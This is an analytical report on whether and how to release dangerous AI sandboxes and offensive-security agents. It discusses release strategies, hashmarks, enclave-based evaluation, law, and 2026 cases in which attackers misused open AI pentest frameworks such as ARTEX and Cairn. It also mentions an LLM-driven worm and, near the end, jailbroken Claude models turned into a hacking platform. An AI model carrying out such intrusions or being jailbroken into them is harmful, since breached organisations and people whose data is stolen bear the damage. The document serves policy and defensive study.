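A harmful release may be likely even if every team able to release a dangerous sandbox is careful and means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain the reason with a simple model in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any one of several groups can act without the others, the most optimistic group in effect decides for all of them.

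In the model, an action has a true value *V*\*, which is negative if the action does more harm than good. Each of *n* groups estimates this value with a random error and acts if its estimate comes out above zero. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is no larger than *x*. A group wrongly approves a harmful action if its error is larger than −*V*\*, which happens with probability

p = 1 − F(−V\*)

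Each group therefore refrains with probability 1 − *p*. If the errors are independent, the probability that all *n* groups refrain is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and the probability that at least one group acts is whatever remains:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 20 groups could each release a harmful sandbox, and each independently has a 5% chance of misjudging it as beneficial, the chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance that at least one group releases it is therefore about 64%. With five groups it would be 23%, and with 50 it would be 92%. To bring the chance of a release down to 5% with 20 groups, each would have to cut its error rate to about 0.25%.

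The 64% figure assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently, but real groups do not. They read the same papers, hire from the same universities and consult the same advisers. If all 20 followed one adviser who is wrong 5% of the time, the chance of a release would be 5%. If they followed four independent advisers, with five groups to each, it would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The average number of mistaken groups is one in all these cases, but correlated mistakes tend to happen together, so usually no group is wrong and occasionally many are.

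But groups that share information may also share a bias. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the argument, notes that if the typical estimate is too optimistic, even a single group may well act wrongly. Academics have a common motive for optimism because, as Lewis and colleagues remark, universities seldom grant tenure for withheld papers. If that motive raised every group's error rate to 30%, even perfectly correlated groups would release a harmful sandbox 30% of the time.

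Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*. A group that could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the curse. It can pool its evidence with the others, defer to a law or a majority vote, or require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. In one version of the model, the action's true value and the errors in the groups' estimates both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. A lone group should then act on any estimate above zero, but each of four groups should wait for an estimate of at least one.

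These remedies are harder to apply to dangerous information than to most things, partly because pooling the evidence may spread the hazard. The 2013 version also points out that outsiders cannot vote sensibly on releasing something they are not allowed to see. A majority can also be less informative than it looks. A reader's comment under the forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* gives the example of a population in which 90% take their opinion from the same guru. The curse also reverses when any member of a group can block an action. If every partner in a consortium can veto release, the most pessimistic partner decides, and useful sandboxes will stay private too often.

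Historical cases are suggestive but hard to judge. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen not to reveal it. The staff of the magazine *The Progressive* then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy kept policy in the hands of a small elite. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to say whether the magazine was wrong. They are more confident that Thomas Austin was wrong to release a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 for hunting. *Horsepox synthesis* (Lewis 2018) discusses the disputed case of a team that built a relative of the smallpox virus from DNA fragments and published the method. Esvelt observes that specialists already knew such work was possible, but that news coverage then explained the implications to everyone else.

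The forum post defends people who act alone. It lists Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman and others who did good by acting against the prevailing view, and argues that punishment, loyalty and ordinary deference already discourage such people enough. Bostrom and colleagues concede that universal conformity might not have improved the past, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access presumably disapproved. But they argue that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse could be real even if it has usefully offset excessive deference.

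For sandboxes, then, the value of the principle of conformity depends a good deal on the pressures developers already face. It would be a useful counterweight at a university that pushes researchers towards release by rewarding publication, but it could do harm at a company that already leans towards silence because it fears embarrassment.

### If someone will release it anyway

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2, a model that writes text, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released them in stages, but before it had finished, two master's students at Brown University replicated and published a version, partly to show that holding back was futile. One of them told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, whereas OpenAI was waiting several months.

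Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should not treat the likelihood that someone else will publish as a reason to release, and should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This suits a professional body drawing up a policy better than it suits a single team. If a team has good evidence that an equivalent sandbox will appear next month, holding back its own would probably delay access by only a month, whatever rule it would want for the field. But if every team reasons this way, together they will cause the release that each considered inevitable.

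Holding a sandbox back can be worthwhile even if it only buys time. A few months may be enough for software makers to fix the flaws in a cyber range or for banks to change how they confirm a payment. But a team wastes the delay if it doesn't tell defenders that they have something to prepare for. Models also improve in the meantime, so people may run much more capable agents in a sandbox released a year later. Delay helps if defenders improve faster than attackers during the wait, which is uncertain for many kinds of sandbox.

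### Who checks the people who hold back

A company that calls its test an information hazard may be protecting the public or hiding a test that makes its product look bad. Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quotes an essay by Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets gives insiders status and power, so they tend to see publication as a danger to national security.

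The usual reply is that someone independent should check a company's claim that its sandbox is dangerous. Bostrom suggests bringing outsiders into decisions about which research to pursue, because scholars tend to think well of their own field. Esvelt proposes that experts from different fields who have no conflicts of interest confidentially review the most hazardous biological projects before work begins. A similar review of a sandbox could catch a false claim of danger that the public has no other way to check, provided the company did not choose the reviewers.

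Secrecy may also concentrate knowledge in a few companies. Seger and colleagues report the same complaint about restricted models, and the 2013 version of the curse argument includes the concession that the principle of conformity could strengthen groups that are already powerful. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the defenders against AI misuse will sometimes be firms such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and could discover a paper's findings themselves. They offer this as a reason to expect less benefit from publication, but it also suggests that secrecy would most hurt organizations without such staff, such as hospitals and small banks.

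People who favour restraint can reply that even with a free sandbox, the hospital would have worse models than an AI company and fewer people to run them. This answers the complaint about unequal capability but not the one about accountability, because if the sandbox were withheld, a regulator still could not check the company's results. Shevlane and Dafoe list transparency about what laboratories are doing among the benefits of open research, but they deliberately leave such benefits out of their security analysis, so a team could accept that analysis in full and still have good reason to publish.

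## The case for releasing some parts, or to some people

A team with good reasons both to publish a sandbox and to withhold it can choose which parts to publish, who gets them and when. People who take this position regard "open or closed" as a false choice. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) makes the same argument about AI model weights.

Partial release makes sense only if the benefits and risks come from different parts of the sandbox, or from different users. If every part helped defenders and attackers in the same proportion, publishing half would bring half the benefit and half the risk, and the team might as well release everything or nothing. Supporters think the benefits and risks usually do have different sources. For example, a researcher checking a blackmail result needs the scenario and the grader, whereas an intruder would have more use for an attacking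 agent and its transcripts.

Few researchers say they have restricted a release for security reasons. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) examined 54 papers that present AI agents for penetration testing. Researchers released their code for 21 of the papers and printed attack prompts without code in six. In only four did they say they were withholding the code or restricting access for that reason. The other 23 papers gave no information about availability. The audit excluded benchmarks, so it covers the kind of agent a cautious team would hold back, but not the environments such a team might publish.

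### Keeping the agent back

The simplest design is to publish the environment and withhold the agent. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) chose this design in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, which describes a self-copying program that used a language model to devise a new attack for each machine it targeted. They plan to open-source the test environment and document how they contained the worm. They are withholding the worm's code, configuration and experimental data, but are working with their university on a process for vetted researchers to request access. They also cut the agent's tools and reasoning procedure from the paper. They never built some features the experiment did not need, such as ways for the worm to cover its tracks, which may be the safest form of withholding because it leaves nothing to leak.

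*CIPHER* (2026), which presents a framework for rerunning published attacks on image generators, divides its software more finely. It promises to publish the engine, the evaluation code and cleaned-up configuration files. The attack modules will be screened, then either stripped of their dangerous parts or given only to verified academic researchers. The decision for each module depends on how easily someone could exploit it, how far it automates an attack, whether it works on other models and whether defences exist.

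A team can also limit the risk through its choice of material. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, built 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Every flaw already had a patch when they included it. If their tests reveal a new flaw, they will withhold the details until a patch exists or the customary 90 days have passed. Many of the tasks also have no reference solution, because writing one is so difficult, so there are fewer solutions that could leak.

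A team gains less by withholding an agent if the agent is easy to rebuild. In 2023 the testing group ARC Evals reported how its agents did on 12 tasks, ranging from a Wikipedia search to a phishing campaign. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* describes how an outsider then built a similar agent around GPT-4, ran it on a laptop and tried nine of the tasks. The new agent completed every task that the group's agents had completed and one more, although it did worse at setting up another language model on a server.

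Both honest researchers and competent attackers can therefore sometimes manage without the original agent. The worm's framework may be harder to replace, since Guan and colleagues count its reasoning procedure among their contributions. The design also assumes that the environment does little harm without its agent, but whether that is true depends on what the environment contains.

### Publishing a sample of the tasks

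Andriushchenko and colleagues published 70% of their harmful tasks and kept the rest private. In this kind of split, the builders write all the tasks the same way, divide them at random, publish one part and run the other themselves. Outsiders can inspect the published tasks and use them as examples when writing their own. If a new AI model later does much better on the public tasks than on the private ones, the likely explanation is contamination, meaning that the public tasks were in its training data.

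Keeping some tasks private protects the measurement more than it protects the public, because most of the harmful tasks are still online. A team could instead publish the mild tasks and withhold the dangerous ones, but then the two sets would differ in content, and a gap between their scores would no longer be good evidence of contamination.

Private tasks are also hard to keep private. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who tests a commercial model through its developer's normal interface sends the developer every prompt in readable form. The developer may promise not to keep the prompts, but the evaluator has to trust that promise, and a prompt can get into training data by accident. The paper cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models.

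### Hashmarks: answers that people can check but not read

A list of questions and correct answers on a subject such as biological weapons would itself be dangerous. In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposed a way to let people check their answers without seeing the correct ones, based on how websites store passwords.

A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, while a slightly different text gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string to the text. In a hashmark, each correct answer *a* to a question *q* appears only as its hash:

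h = H(a, q)

A tester asks a model the question, computes H(*a*′, *q*) from its answer *a*′, and compares the result with *h*. The answer is right if the two strings match. If they differ, the tester learns only that this answer was wrong.

The hash includes the question as a "salt", so an attacker has to hash a long list of likely answers again for each question, rather than hashing it once and using the results for the whole set.

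Not even the person who compiles the set sees the answers. Several experts write questions and hash their answers. The compiler, whom Bricman calls the auditor, sends each question to the other experts, who answer it and hash their answers in the same way. The auditor then drops any question that too few experts answered or for which the hashes don't match, and publishes the rest.

The weakness is that an attacker can hash one candidate after another until something matches. Bricman therefore recommends a hash function that is deliberately slow and uses a lot of memory, which makes it hard to try many guesses at once. With the settings the paper suggests (argon2id, with 128 rehashings and 100 mebibytes of memory), one core of an ordinary computer computes about one hash a minute.

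That is no obstacle if a question has four options. The attacker hashes three of them, and if none matches, the answer is the fourth. This takes three minutes at most. The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 four-option questions, so if its builders had published it as a hashmark, an attacker using a single core could have recovered every answer within 64 hours. Making the hash ten times slower would extend that to about four weeks but would slow honest testers by the same factor.

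A random string of 12 lower-case letters and digits is much harder to guess, since it has 36¹², or about 4.7 × 10¹⁸, possible values. Most real answers fall between these two cases. The table gives the longest time an attacker would need to find one answer at one hash per core per minute.

| Form of the answer | Candidates | One core | 1,000 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 minute | 1 minute |
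| Four options | 4 | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
| A name from a list of 100,000 chemicals | 100,000 | 69 days | 100 minutes |
| A random 12-character string | 4.7 × 10¹⁸ | 9 trillion years | 9 billion years |

Long free-text answers are safer because there are usually more plausible candidates, but an answer drawn from a short list is no safer for being long. An attacker can also ask a language model to rank the candidates. If the right chemical is among the model's first hundred guesses, the search takes less than two hours instead of 69 days. Bricman concedes that the slow hash and the salt are the only defences against this, but replies that a model able to guess so well already has some of the knowledge. That is reasonable, but it means hashmarks give less protection as models improve.

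The answers also have to be unambiguous. Suppose the question is which element has atomic number 74. "Tungsten" and "wolfram" are both correct, but only one will match the hash. The answer is also too easy to guess, because an attacker could try all 118 known elements in about two hours. Bricman advises asking for answers that are obscure but have a single standard form.

Hashing suits question sets better than it suits sandboxes. The grader of a capture-the-flag task could store a hash of the flag, and nobody could guess a long random flag. But the agent has to be able to find the flag somewhere in the environment, and so can anyone who downloads the environment and looks through its files.

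### Tests that return only a score

A stricter design keeps the questions private too. An outsider supplies a model, the test owner supplies the questions, and only a score comes out. *TRUCE* (2024) describes two ways to do this. Both sides can give their material to a third party they trust. Or they can encrypt it and send it to a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where the hardware encrypts everything in memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it.

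Trask and colleagues carried out what they believe is the first test of this kind to pair one organisation's frontier-class model with another's closed benchmark. Their procedure works as follows:

1. One side rents an enclave from a cloud provider and starts it. This side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. The chip signs a hash of the software running in the enclave. Both sides check that it matches the software they agreed on.
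3. The model's owner uploads the weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator uploads the prompts and the scoring code. Either side may black out parts of its code, provided that a program confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
4. Each side reviews what it can see of the other's code, and nothing runs until both approve.
5. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to one side or both, as they agreed beforehand.

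Google DeepMind supplied a small commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI, handled the prompts, which came from a reserve that no model had processed. Singapore's AI safety institute supplied a private set for a second test. Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing needed.

The trial fell short of the design in two ways. Gemini's code relied on proprietary components that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI agreed to proceed without a full check of the code. The guarantee also assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker do not conspire against the user, but Google was the cloud provider, owned the model, and ran the service that verified the chip's signature. AVERI therefore still had to place some trust in the company it was testing. The tests consisted of prompts, and a cyber range with dozens of machines would be much harder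 to fit into an enclave.

A scoring service that returns only a total can still reveal the answers if people may submit as often as they like. Bricman describes changing one answer at a time and checking whether the total changes. If an exam has 100 four-option questions, an outsider who knows only the questions could switch one reply from A to B. If the total rises, B is right, and if it falls, A was right. If it stays the same, one more submission decides between C and D. The outsider could recover the whole answer key in about 200 submissions, so the service has to limit attempts.

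Honest users also learn less from a score than from a sandbox they can inspect. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites Charnock and colleagues, who argue that restricting outside evaluators' access to models leads them to miss more problems and weakens trust in the results. Someone who cannot see the test faces a similar difficulty, because a low score might mean that the model is weak, that it refused, or that the task does not work.

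### Approving users individually

Some researchers need to take a sandbox apart, so a score is of little use to them. A team can approve these researchers one at a time.

Özcan and colleagues offer the fullest scheme of this kind, though they wrote it for model weights. Government AI safety institutes would work with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons to set risk thresholds and testing methods, and developers would assess each model against them before release. Most models could stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded the thresholds but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, under rules like those for sensitive biomedical databases. Other researchers could use it in a hosted environment without downloading the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers, which would leave most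 of the world without access to them.

A publisher could set different levels of access for different parts of a sandbox. Parts could be open by default, with only approved users able to download the riskier ones. Everyone else could connect their own agents to a hosted version on the publisher's machines.

The thresholds are harder to transfer, because a sandbox can become more dangerous as models improve. The publisher might then want to move it to a stricter tier, but it would be too late if the sandbox were already open.

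Controls on the model can sometimes replace controls on the sandbox. Wang and colleagues ran their tests under programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic disable some safeguards for approved security researchers. With those safeguards disabled, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced working attacks for 120 of the 898 tasks. When the team restored OpenAI's usual filters, the filters blocked the agent before it used any tools in 88% of cases, and the agent made no progress towards an attack in the rest.

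The filters don't stop someone using an open-weight model. This mattered little in these tests because GLM-5.1, an earlier version of the model Hugging Face used in July 2026, succeeded on only four tasks and refused 23. It will matter more as open-weight models improve.

Whoever controls access has to decide whom to trust. Guan and colleagues are leaving this to a process at their university, *CIPHER*'s developers plan to admit verified academics, and the commercial programmes leave the choice to AI companies. A university post is easy to verify but weak evidence of good intentions. Requiring one also shuts out independent researchers and the security staff of hospitals and small banks. Happe and Cito acknowledge that deciding who may use cyber capabilities raises questions of fairness and policing. An AI company that fears embarrassment could favour friendly applicants.

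Every approved user could also leak the files. If 100 people have copies and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking theirs, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. After a leak, attackers who look for a copy may well find one, while honest people whose applications failed may avoid using it. Hosted access reduces this risk because users never hold the files.

But hosting and vetting cost money. Özcan and colleagues warn developers to expect continuing bills for infrastructure and monitoring. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review had replaced computing as the main obstacles to their tests. These burdens are heaviest for a small academic team whose grant runs out. An open repository can stay useful after its developers have moved on, but a gated sandbox closes to new users if nobody reads their applications.

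### Giving defenders a head start

A team can also give selected defenders time to prepare, then publish everything. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) calculates when this is likely to work. The paper is about model weights, but its reasoning also applies to a sandbox that contains working attacks.

Selected defenders get a copy at once and everyone else gets it after *τ* years. The head start helps only if the defenders have their protection in place before two other things happen: the public release, and the moment when attackers get an adequate substitute from somewhere else. Let *μ* be the rate at which defenders finish, so that they take 1/*μ* years on average, and let *λ* be the rate at which attackers find a substitute. If both rates are constant and independent of each other, the chance of success is

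P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction is the chance that the defenders would finish first if they had unlimited time. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the release date.

In Commey's main example, defenders need about five months on average (*μ* = 2.5) and attackers just over a year (*λ* = 0.95). A three-month delay succeeds 42% of the time and a one-year delay 70%, but even an endless delay would succeed only 72% of the time. If defenders need two years and attackers three months, a one-year delay succeeds 11% of the time, and a longer delay would add little because the defenders are too slow.

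A delay may also hold up defenders more than attackers. An intelligence service may steal or build a substitute while a small hospital has to wait for the release. In Commey's model, if the tool is equally useful to both groups, release adds more to whichever group would otherwise have taken longer to get something similar. This fits the advice of Lewis and colleagues to treat sophisticated and unskilled attackers differently, since a novice is unlikely to find a substitute and so gains almost the full benefit of a public copy.

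Commey's numbers are illustrative. He compared permanent control, a defender-first delay and two kinds of immediate release under thousands of combinations of assumptions, and each option was best under some of them. How often each was best depended heavily on the range of values he allowed. The model is therefore more useful for working out what a team needs to estimate than for choosing among the options.

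### Licences, platform rules and laws

Publishers often add a warning or a licence that forbids misuse, but such terms are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models served Chinese military purposes even though Meta's licence prohibited this. Many sandboxes have no such terms. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences permit any use, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, does not accept licences that exclude particular fields of activity. A copyright owner can also sue only people it can identify, and the threat of a copyright suit is unlikely to deter someone planning extortion. A signed agreement in a gated release is somewhat stronger, because the publisher knows who signed it and can cut that person off from updates.

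Academic conferences have more influence over researchers, who want their papers accepted. Happe and Cito list six security conferences with ethics requirements for 2026, all of which reserve the right to reject papers whose authors ignore them. USENIX Security, for example, requires authors to describe how they have reduced the risks or to list those that remain. Happe and Cito doubt that these requirements will change much, because authors can meet most of them by documenting possible harms. They want conferences to ask explicitly about the conditions of release.

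GitHub, which hosts a great deal of open-source code, revised its policy in June 2021 after security researchers objected to its removal of attack code for flaws in Microsoft Exchange. The policy explicitly permits research on vulnerabilities, malware and exploits, including dual-use tools. It forbids using the site to support an ongoing attack, for instance by having malware download its components from there. If such abuse becomes widespread, GitHub may put the material behind a login or, as a last resort, remove it. The policy encourages but does not require publishers of risky code to add a warning and a contact address. Most AI sandboxes could easily comply with these rules.

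Germany's 2007 law on hacking tools, section 202c of the criminal code, sounds more threatening. It punishes people who make or distribute programs whose purpose is to gain unlawful access to data or intercept it, and security professionals feared that it would cover their ordinary tools. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court interpreted it narrowly. The law covers a program only if its maker developed or modified it intending it to be used for such crimes, and there must be outward signs of that intention, so it is not enough that the program could be used for crime. On this reading, the developers of a research sandbox would probably be safe, but someone who advertised an agent for breaking into other people's accounts would not.

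Export rules matter most for gated release. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) recount that the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among governments on exports of weapons and dual-use goods, added intrusion software to its controls in 2013. Researchers, bug-bounty platforms and large software vendors protested that the rules would obstruct routine work such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders. The United States declined to adopt the original wording, and the participating governments later narrowed it to allow harmless security work. The European Union's Regulation 2021/821 also controls intrusion software.

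Both sets of rules also exempt software that is available to anyone without restrictions on passing it on. A team might therefore need an export licence to send an attacking agent to one vetted researcher abroad, yet need none to post the same agent online for everyone.

Current laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) barely apply to publishers of sandboxes. The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates AI systems and general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Neither covers a university that publishes a cyber range without a model. A company such as Anthropic has duties under these laws because of its models, but neither law sets specific conditions for publishing test scenarios. An agent framework that comes with a model might count as an AI system under the AI Act, though the Act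 has exemptions for scientific research and for some free software. Ordinary criminal law still applies to a publisher who knowingly helps someone carry out an attack.

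## Do free tools make attackers more capable?

A publisher can stay within the law and still help criminals. Opponents of release expect free tools to let more attackers break into more targets, while supporters expect attackers to break in without them. Neither side had much evidence about AI tools until the second half of 2026, when criminals and spies began using free AI hacking programs on a large scale.

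### Counting only the added harm

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues wrote their 2024 framework for AI models that anyone can download, but its six steps work for other releases too. Suppose a developer wants to publish a program that uses AI agents to break into company networks. The steps would be:

1. *Identify the threat.* Who might misuse the program, and for what? A teenager attacking a school and an intelligence service stealing chip designs need separate answers.
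2. *Estimate the existing risk.* How much of this harm do attackers already cause with the tools they have?
3. *List the existing defences.* How well do patches, login checks and monitoring already limit the damage?
4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* Does the program let attackers do more than they could with an ordinary scanner, a chatbot or a framework of their own?
5. *Judge how hard the added risk is to defend against.* Can the existing defences cope if attacks become faster or more numerous?
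6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* Which of these answers are guesses, and which of them would change the conclusion?

When Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to automated searches for software flaws, they judged that open models added little risk, but they reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images made of real people without their consent. In Tech Brew's interview *Are open-source AI models worth the risk?*, Bommasani said that much of the AI-generated child abuse material came specifically from open models. Most malicious use is harder to trace to a tool. He also pointed out that an open model may be little help to a state that could build its own.

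A simple formula shows what an analyst would need to know. Let *A* be the number of attackers, *T* the number of targets each one tries, *s* the share of targets they break into and *L* the average loss from a break-in. The total harm is

H = A × T × s × L

and the marginal risk of a release is *H* with the release minus *H* without it. Suppose 50 groups use a free framework, each attacks 40 organisations, and 5% of the attacks succeed. That makes 100 break-ins. If the framework did not exist, perhaps 30 of the groups would have built or bought something slower and attacked 20 organisations each, with the same success rate. That makes 30 break-ins, so the release added 70. News reports count the 100. Nobody can observe the 30 directly, and most of the disagreement is about how large that number is.

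### ARTEX

The best-documented case is ARTEX, an agent framework for penetration testing that a developer using the name Autumn-27 published on GitHub in July 2026. According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), the user connects a model of their choice and names a target and a goal. One agent divides the goal into tasks, and other agents carry them out with security tools. The agents record their findings in a shared graph.

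The developer of ARTEX, an autonomous penetration testing framework, said it was for authorised testing. Within ten weeks, between 1,500 and 2,000 GitHub users had starred it to show their interest. By August attackers were using it too. The FBI notice *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026) lists victims in finance, government, defence, healthcare and other fields. In South Korea, attackers used ARTEX against financial institutions and took personal information about some 67,000 people.

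The notice also reports that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, but it does not compare this with what the same attackers could do by hand. The FBI adds that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. This would be strong evidence of uplift if it came from observing novices with and without the tool, but the notice credits these points to outside research, much of it by companies that investigate attacks and sell protection against them.

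CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes the largest campaign that has a clear count. Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for a Chinese-linked group active since 2021. According to KIberblick's summary of the findings, *ARTEX* (2026), the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days, starting on 17 October. CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a successful break-in at nine of them. At least 12 others faced password guessing and searches for login details.

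Nine confirmed break-ins among more than 200 targets is a rate of under 5%, though the true number may be higher because investigators rarely see everything. CrowdStrike thinks the group used ARTEX to get into more places in less time, not to take on a new kind of mission. In the formula, *T* rises for an attacker who was already capable. A person was still in charge. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes an operator directing a hierarchy of agents, which in one intrusion read about 1.4 billion tokens (fragments of text) for planning alone.

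A free framework can therefore still be expensive to run. Some attackers avoid the expense by stealing access to AI models. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that Amazon's investigators found groups that used ARTEX to hunt for credentials to AI models, then used the stolen access to continue hunting.

Other figures need more care because sources differ on how much access the attackers gained. Storm-0940, a second Chinese-linked group, used ARTEX in a campaign against customers of the software company ConnectWise. *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the group targeted hundreds of organisations and gained privileged access to some. The FBI's notice says that the compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer systems, but the version reprinted in JC Post's *FBI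 warning* (2026) refers only to attempted sign-ins.

The same caution applies to counts of installations. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. A panel may belong to a criminal, a professional tester or a curious student. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*, which gave a slightly earlier count of 1,400, reported that at least a tenth ran alongside other malicious tools. The purpose of most of the panels is therefore unknown, as is the number of defenders who found ARTEX useful.

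### Cairn, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI

ARTEX was one of several such tools. Cairn is another open-source framework in which a model reviews the information it has, chooses one action, runs it and records the result. *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), by Unit 42, the research unit of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how Chinese-speaking attackers used Cairn. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026, and gained unauthorised access or stole data at ten. The shortest operation took 20 minutes and the longest more than 50 hours.

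Unit 42 thinks one person or a small team did all of this. A small team would once have taken longer to attack 19 organisations, because each intrusion took up somebody's time. But the agents exploited familiar weaknesses, such as poor passwords and old, unpatched flaws. Unit 42 concluded that AI had raised the volume and coverage of attacks but not their complexity, and that the usual defences still work.

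The attackers ran a modified copy of Cairn with attack skills that the public version lacks. For one target, somebody had gathered passwords and network details before the agents started. The attackers were not beginners and could probably have built a loop like Cairn's themselves, so downloading it may have saved them development time more than it gave them a new ability.

ThreatBook, a Chinese security firm, bought CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026 and withdrew the open-source version about two months later because attackers were using it. By then the project had more than 1,300 forks and 7,400 stars, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). Its front page had told users to test only systems that they owned or had permission to test. In one campaign, attackers used the tool against educational organisations in Africa and Latin America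 and went on to take over whole networks.

Less detail is available about PentAGI, a similar framework with a web interface. Talos found more than 700 copies reachable over the internet. Google's investigators saw attackers use PentAGI and Cairn while targeting an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia.

PentestGPT is the closest of these tools to a research release because it began as an academic project in 2023. 박 (2026), in *누구나 내려받는 '침투테스트 AI'…악용 땐 공격무기 돌변*, published a Talos screenshot showing a Chinese-speaking hacking group running PentestGPT. The group had connected it to Anthropic's Claude Opus models and was using it to attack web servers and collect information from compromised systems.

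These reports are good evidence that free frameworks let attackers try more targets, but weaker evidence that the tools bring in new attackers. Talos says that open release and the later forks "almost certainly facilitated adoption" by different groups, mostly financially motivated criminals and groups linked to China. But a group may switch to a free tool because it is convenient, so adoption alone doesn't show that the tool made the group more capable. Italy's national cyber response team goes further, saying that such agents let even loosely organised attackers reach a level that used to depend on skilled people. If that is right, *A* is rising as well as *T*.

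More attacks can overwhelm defenders even if each attack is simple. John Hultquist of Google told Sabin (2026), in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*, that incident response firms were stretched to capacity and that some were turning cases away. He also said that autonomous attacks generate a lot of suspicious activity, which may make them easier to detect. But a thief who needs only an hour may not care about being detected after that.

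### What happens after a takedown

Autumn-27 removed ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October 2026. *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026) quotes a statement in which the developer said that the attacks ran "entirely counter to my original intent" and that ARTEX would become closed-source. The FBI reported in November that forks, translated versions, archived copies and a paid edition were still available. Cox spoke to several people who were publicly offering the code for download.

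Vapor Panda's campaign began nine days after the takedown. The group may already have had a copy, in which case nothing the developer did in October could have stopped it. Otherwise, it must have found another copy. Independent forks of CyberStrikeAI also stayed online after its takedown. A takedown may still deter casual users who would have tried the tool if it had been easy to download, but nobody has counted them.

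A takedown also makes the remaining copies less trustworthy. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that one copy of ARTEX contained a backdoor, a hidden way in for whoever planted it. ThreatBook told users to question the "safety and reliability" of any CyberStrikeAI fork. Even a copy without a backdoor can be risky. According to The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026), two security teams showed that a system ARTEX is attacking can run its own code inside the container where ARTEX keeps its credentials.

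A tampered copy of ARTEX may be unreliable for criminals, but it would also expose the client passwords and network maps that a penetration tester keeps on the same machine. Before the takedown, testers had one official version and a developer who could repair it. Afterwards, a careful tester would probably stop using ARTEX, while a careless criminal might carry on. Publishing a risky tool and then withdrawing it can therefore cause most of the harm of release with less of the benefit.

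### Attackers who managed without the releases

Attackers were using AI agents before ARTEX appeared. In June 2026, a witness told the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) that a suspected Chinese-linked group had used a multi-agent penetration testing framework against Asian technology firms. SANS, a security training organisation, recounts that the attackers in the espionage campaign Anthropic disrupted in 2025 built their own framework around Claude. By June 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal was also selling a scanning platform built on Claude models he had jailbroken, or tricked into ignoring their safeguards. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* that the criminal went from a forum post to a product in three months.

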